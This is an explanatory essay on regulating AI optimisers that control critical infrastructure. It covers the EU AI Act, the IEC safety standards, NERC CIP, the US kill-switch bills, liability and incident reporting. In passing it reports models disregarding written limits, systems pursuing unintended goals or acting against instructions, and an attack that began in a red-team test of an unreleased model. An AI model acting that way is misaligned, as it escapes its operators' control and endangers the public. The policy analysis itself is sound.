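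None of this applies yet, because the July amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date is fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists critical infrastructure among the affected areas. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

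A system already in service by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private power company could therefore install an optimiser in November 2027 and run it for years outside the Act. Separate arrangements apply to systems intended for public authorities, and these might cover a municipal waterworks.

### Safety standards that predate learned controllers

Two international standards cover the trips and safety systems behind an optimiser. IEC 61508 is the general standard, which manufacturers of safety devices use. IEC 61511 adapts it for the companies that design, install and run safety systems in process plants, including non-nuclear power stations. Neither is a law, but HSE treats IEC 61511 as good practice, and American workplace-safety inspectors take a similar view at plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals.

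IEC 61511 requires enough separation between the safety system and normal control that a fault in normal control cannot compromise the safety system. An optimiser that writes setpoints belongs to normal control, and the standard limits how much faith designers may place in it. They may assume that a protective limit programmed into an ordinary control system reduces risk by a factor of ten at most. They also may not assume that ordinary control will fail dangerously less often than

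10⁻⁵ per hour × 8,760 hours = 0.088 times a year,

or about once in 11 years. With a trip that sticks at random 1 time in 100, that rate gives an accident roughly once in 1,100 years. If an optimiser made the trip act every month, there would be an accident about every eight years. A plant that added the optimiser without redoing this calculation would be relying on a figure nearly 140 times too favourable.

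The standards give little guidance on AI. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 grades safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the most reliable, and advises against using AI to correct software faults at SIL 2 and above. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published a more detailed technical report, TR 5469, which separates AI inside a safety function from AI that affects one indirectly, for instance by changing how often the function has to act. A setpoint optimiser would usually affect safety functions indirectly. But a technical report contains no requirements, and in 2025 the two bodies were still drafting a fuller specification, TS 22440.

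For American plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals, the strongest legal duty is probably management of change. Federal workplace-safety rules require the employer to review changes to technology, equipment and procedures before making them, and giving an optimiser control of a valve should count as such a change. The employer remains responsible even if a contractor does the work.

### Power stations, waterworks and NIST

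The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding cybersecurity rules for the grid, known as NERC CIP. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees their enforcement in the United States, where fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The rules cover computers whose failure or misuse could affect the main grid within 15 minutes. They would normally cover an optimiser that adjusts generators at a large power station, whether or not it uses AI, but might not cover one that only drafts the next day's schedule. The registered owner or operator would be responsible for a covered optimiser.

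At the more important sites, the owner must control network access, approve software changes and keep a record of each system's configuration. Those duties could prevent a test program from reaching live generators. They would be less effective against an optimiser with the wrong goal, because the configuration record covers items such as installed software, open network ports and security patches. An engineer could change one weight in the optimiser's objective without altering any of these.

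Water systems fall outside NERC CIP. A 2018 federal law requires American water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to automated equipment, but it focuses on malicious acts and natural hazards. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to routine inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the requirement that October after states and water associations challenged it in court. A water system that floods a street because of a bad setpoint may violate its permits or owe compensation, but no comparable federal rule requires it to check the setpoint first.

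NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. NIST adapts it to particular uses through documents called profiles, such as one for generative AI in 2024. A profile for critical infrastructure would also be voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract required it. The Stop Rogue AI Act, proposed in Congress, would have NIST write standards for using AI agents securely, with several layers of protection, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

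### The American kill-switch bills

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require certain companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so.

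A company would be covered only if it met all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices.
- It offers that technology to outside users.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

A controller trained on one plant's records would almost certainly cost far less, and a utility that uses it only on its own pumps has no outside users. DHS would have to update the definitions every year and could widen them then, but it would also have to consider the burden on small businesses.

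The bill could still affect a plant that rents a large language model, because DHS might order the developer to withdraw the model, and the developer would have to warn customers only "to the extent practicable". When writing the rules, however, DHS would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model or moving an operation to a backup.

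The bill's definition of an incident would cover some wrong-objective cases if the software were large enough to fall under the bill. It includes a system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, and a system acting against instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The Merrimack Valley explosions killed one person, so they would have met that test only because of the damage they caused.

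However, the definition leaves out anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began in such a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a developer whose test reached the internet might lose the red-teaming exemption. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", which might include a supervised trial of an optimiser at a working plant. The EU's Act, by contrast, exempts research and testing before a product's release but not tests in real-world conditions.

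Companies could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. They would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If DHS did not reply within five days, the request would fail. A company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Republican Senator John Kennedy's separate AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. Unlike H.R. 9917, it would let the company decide whether to use the switch. Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. According to Anews, Paul argued that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for drug-prescription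 analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wanted a vote before the session ended in January. Paul's objection prevented quick passage of the Senate bill but did not kill it. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of the main AI bills to advance. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026).

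### Who answers for the mistake

Suppose a town's waterworks buys pump-scheduling software from an integrator, a firm that connects programs to control equipment. The software sends setpoints to a vendor's PLCs and uses a language model from an AI company. The table gives each party's usual role.

| Party | What it decides | Likely position under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Whether to connect the software, with what limits and staff | Deployer, or provider if it builds the system for its own use |
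| Integrator | Which sensors the software reads and which pumps it commands | Provider if it sells the system under its own name |
| Equipment vendor | How the PLC checks commands; any built-in AI | Provider of the AI it builds in |
| Model developer | How the language model behaves; the uses it permits | Separate duties for general-purpose models |

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. Most design duties fall on the provider, while the deployer must use the system as instructed and supervise it. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it rebrands or substantially modifies someone else's system, or puts it to a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A waterworks that put an office chatbot in charge of its chlorine dosing could therefore become responsible for the chatbot's design. The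 original provider must still plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes misuse arising from interaction with other systems and may well cover connecting the software to the wrong pump.

Blame depends on the error as well as each party's role. If the integrator left out the minimum pressure, it probably broke its contract, but the waterworks accepted the software without testing that limit. If the town's own fitter moved a sensor, the owner has nobody else to pursue. If a vendor's update switched the output to another pump, the vendor would be partly at fault, and so would the owner if it never retested. If the language model ignored a clear written limit, the developer would no doubt argue that the integrator should have enforced the limit in the PLC. That argument would be strong, since models are known to disregard instructions.

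Regulators and courts penalised the companies that owned the equipment in the Merrimack Valley and at Taum Sauk, although an outside engineer had reprogrammed the Taum Sauk probes. Holding the owner responsible gives the public one party to pursue, and the owner can recover some of the cost through its contracts. But a small utility may have little power to negotiate such a contract with a large AI company.

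European law is moving some responsibility to suppliers. New product-liability rules, which apply to goods sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. An injured resident must prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was negligent. The waterworks could not use these rules to recover the cost of its own damaged pumps.

Crowell & Moring describe two US bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Ordinary contract and negligence law would still govern a flood caused by an authorised but mistaken command.

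### What a plant has to report

Incident reporting could show whether wrong-objective deployments are rare or merely unpublicised, but many of the reporting rules are about attacks. NERC CIP requires reports of malicious or suspicious events. CIRCIA, a 2022 law, requires critical-infrastructure companies to report major cyber incidents to CISA, which was still writing the detailed rules in 2025. The law defines an incident as something done "without lawful authority", which would seem to exclude an optimiser that its owner installed and misconfigured.

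Reporting rules based on an incident's effect are more useful here. The EU's NIS2 directive on network security makes large water and energy companies report serious disruption of their services even when nobody attacked them. A separate NERC standard, EOP-004, covers large losses of electricity supply.

| Rule | Main deadline | Would it cover an honest misconfiguration? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | 15 days; 2 days for critical infrastructure | Yes, if the optimiser is high-risk |
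| NIS2 | First warning within 24 hours | Yes, if it seriously disrupts the service |
| NERC CIP | One hour for a successful attack | Probably not |
| NERC EOP-004 | About 24 hours | Yes, if the loss of supply is large enough |
| CIRCIA | 72 hours | Probably not |
| H.R. 9917 (proposed) | 15 days | Only for the largest commercial models |

Under the AI Act, a disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and "irreversible". Engineers restored power after the Iberian blackout, so a similar blackout caused by AI might not meet that test, although it would still be reportable if it caused deaths or serious damage to property.

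Near misses are a larger gap, because if a trip stops an optimiser from overfilling a tank, there is no death, blackout or spill to report, and operators of other plants with the same software don't hear about it. A framework from Senator Maria Cantwell would require AI developers to report failures of critical safeguards and loss of control over agents, but developers may never hear that a trip has acted. H.R. 9917 would exempt companies' non-public reports from freedom-of-information laws. This might make companies franker with DHS, but it would do little to help a plant engineer looking for precedents.

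### Binding, sector-specific and voluntary rules

Supporters of binding rules argue that companies should not decide for themselves whether to keep control of their systems. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, said no law guarantees that the makers of the most powerful models can shut them down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The September 2026 accord between the White House and leading technology companies is voluntary, as is the December 2025 joint guidance on AI in plants. Experience in the gas industry supports the general argument. NiSource knew by 2015 what a broken sensing line could do, but it did not map the lines across its low-pressure networks until after the explosions.

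Opponents worry that rules will be too broad. Paul's prescription example is a fair criticism of a mandate without a clear boundary, but less fair to H.R. 9917, which has high thresholds. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the July amendment made mostly cosmetic changes and allowed more time. General rules can also require the wrong action. For example, a duty to switch off that suits a chatbot would be wrong for a reactor's cooling system.

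Sector-specific rules avoid some of this, and they can also be binding, as NERC CIP is. The EU moved towards this approach with its July amendment, under which machines with AI components have to meet only the machinery safety rules, as long as protection stays equivalent. This approach has a strong practical advantage for plant optimisers, because the danger depends on the equipment they control. A program that cost $5,000 to train can overfill a reservoir as easily as one that cost $100 million.

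Sector regulators can be slow, however. PHMSA's gas rule is still unfinished eight years after the explosions. These regulators also have little power over an AI company whose model is used in many industries, so general rules for developers would still be needed. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan is revising a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

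Waterworks have the most to gain from a binding sector rule, because American ones have so few such rules at present. The rule could apply to any program that writes to a PLC, and require hard limits outside the program, a test of every output before first use, and a report whenever a trip has to stop the program. Larger utilities already do much of this, but a town with two operators might find the paperwork too much and decide not to use an optimiser.
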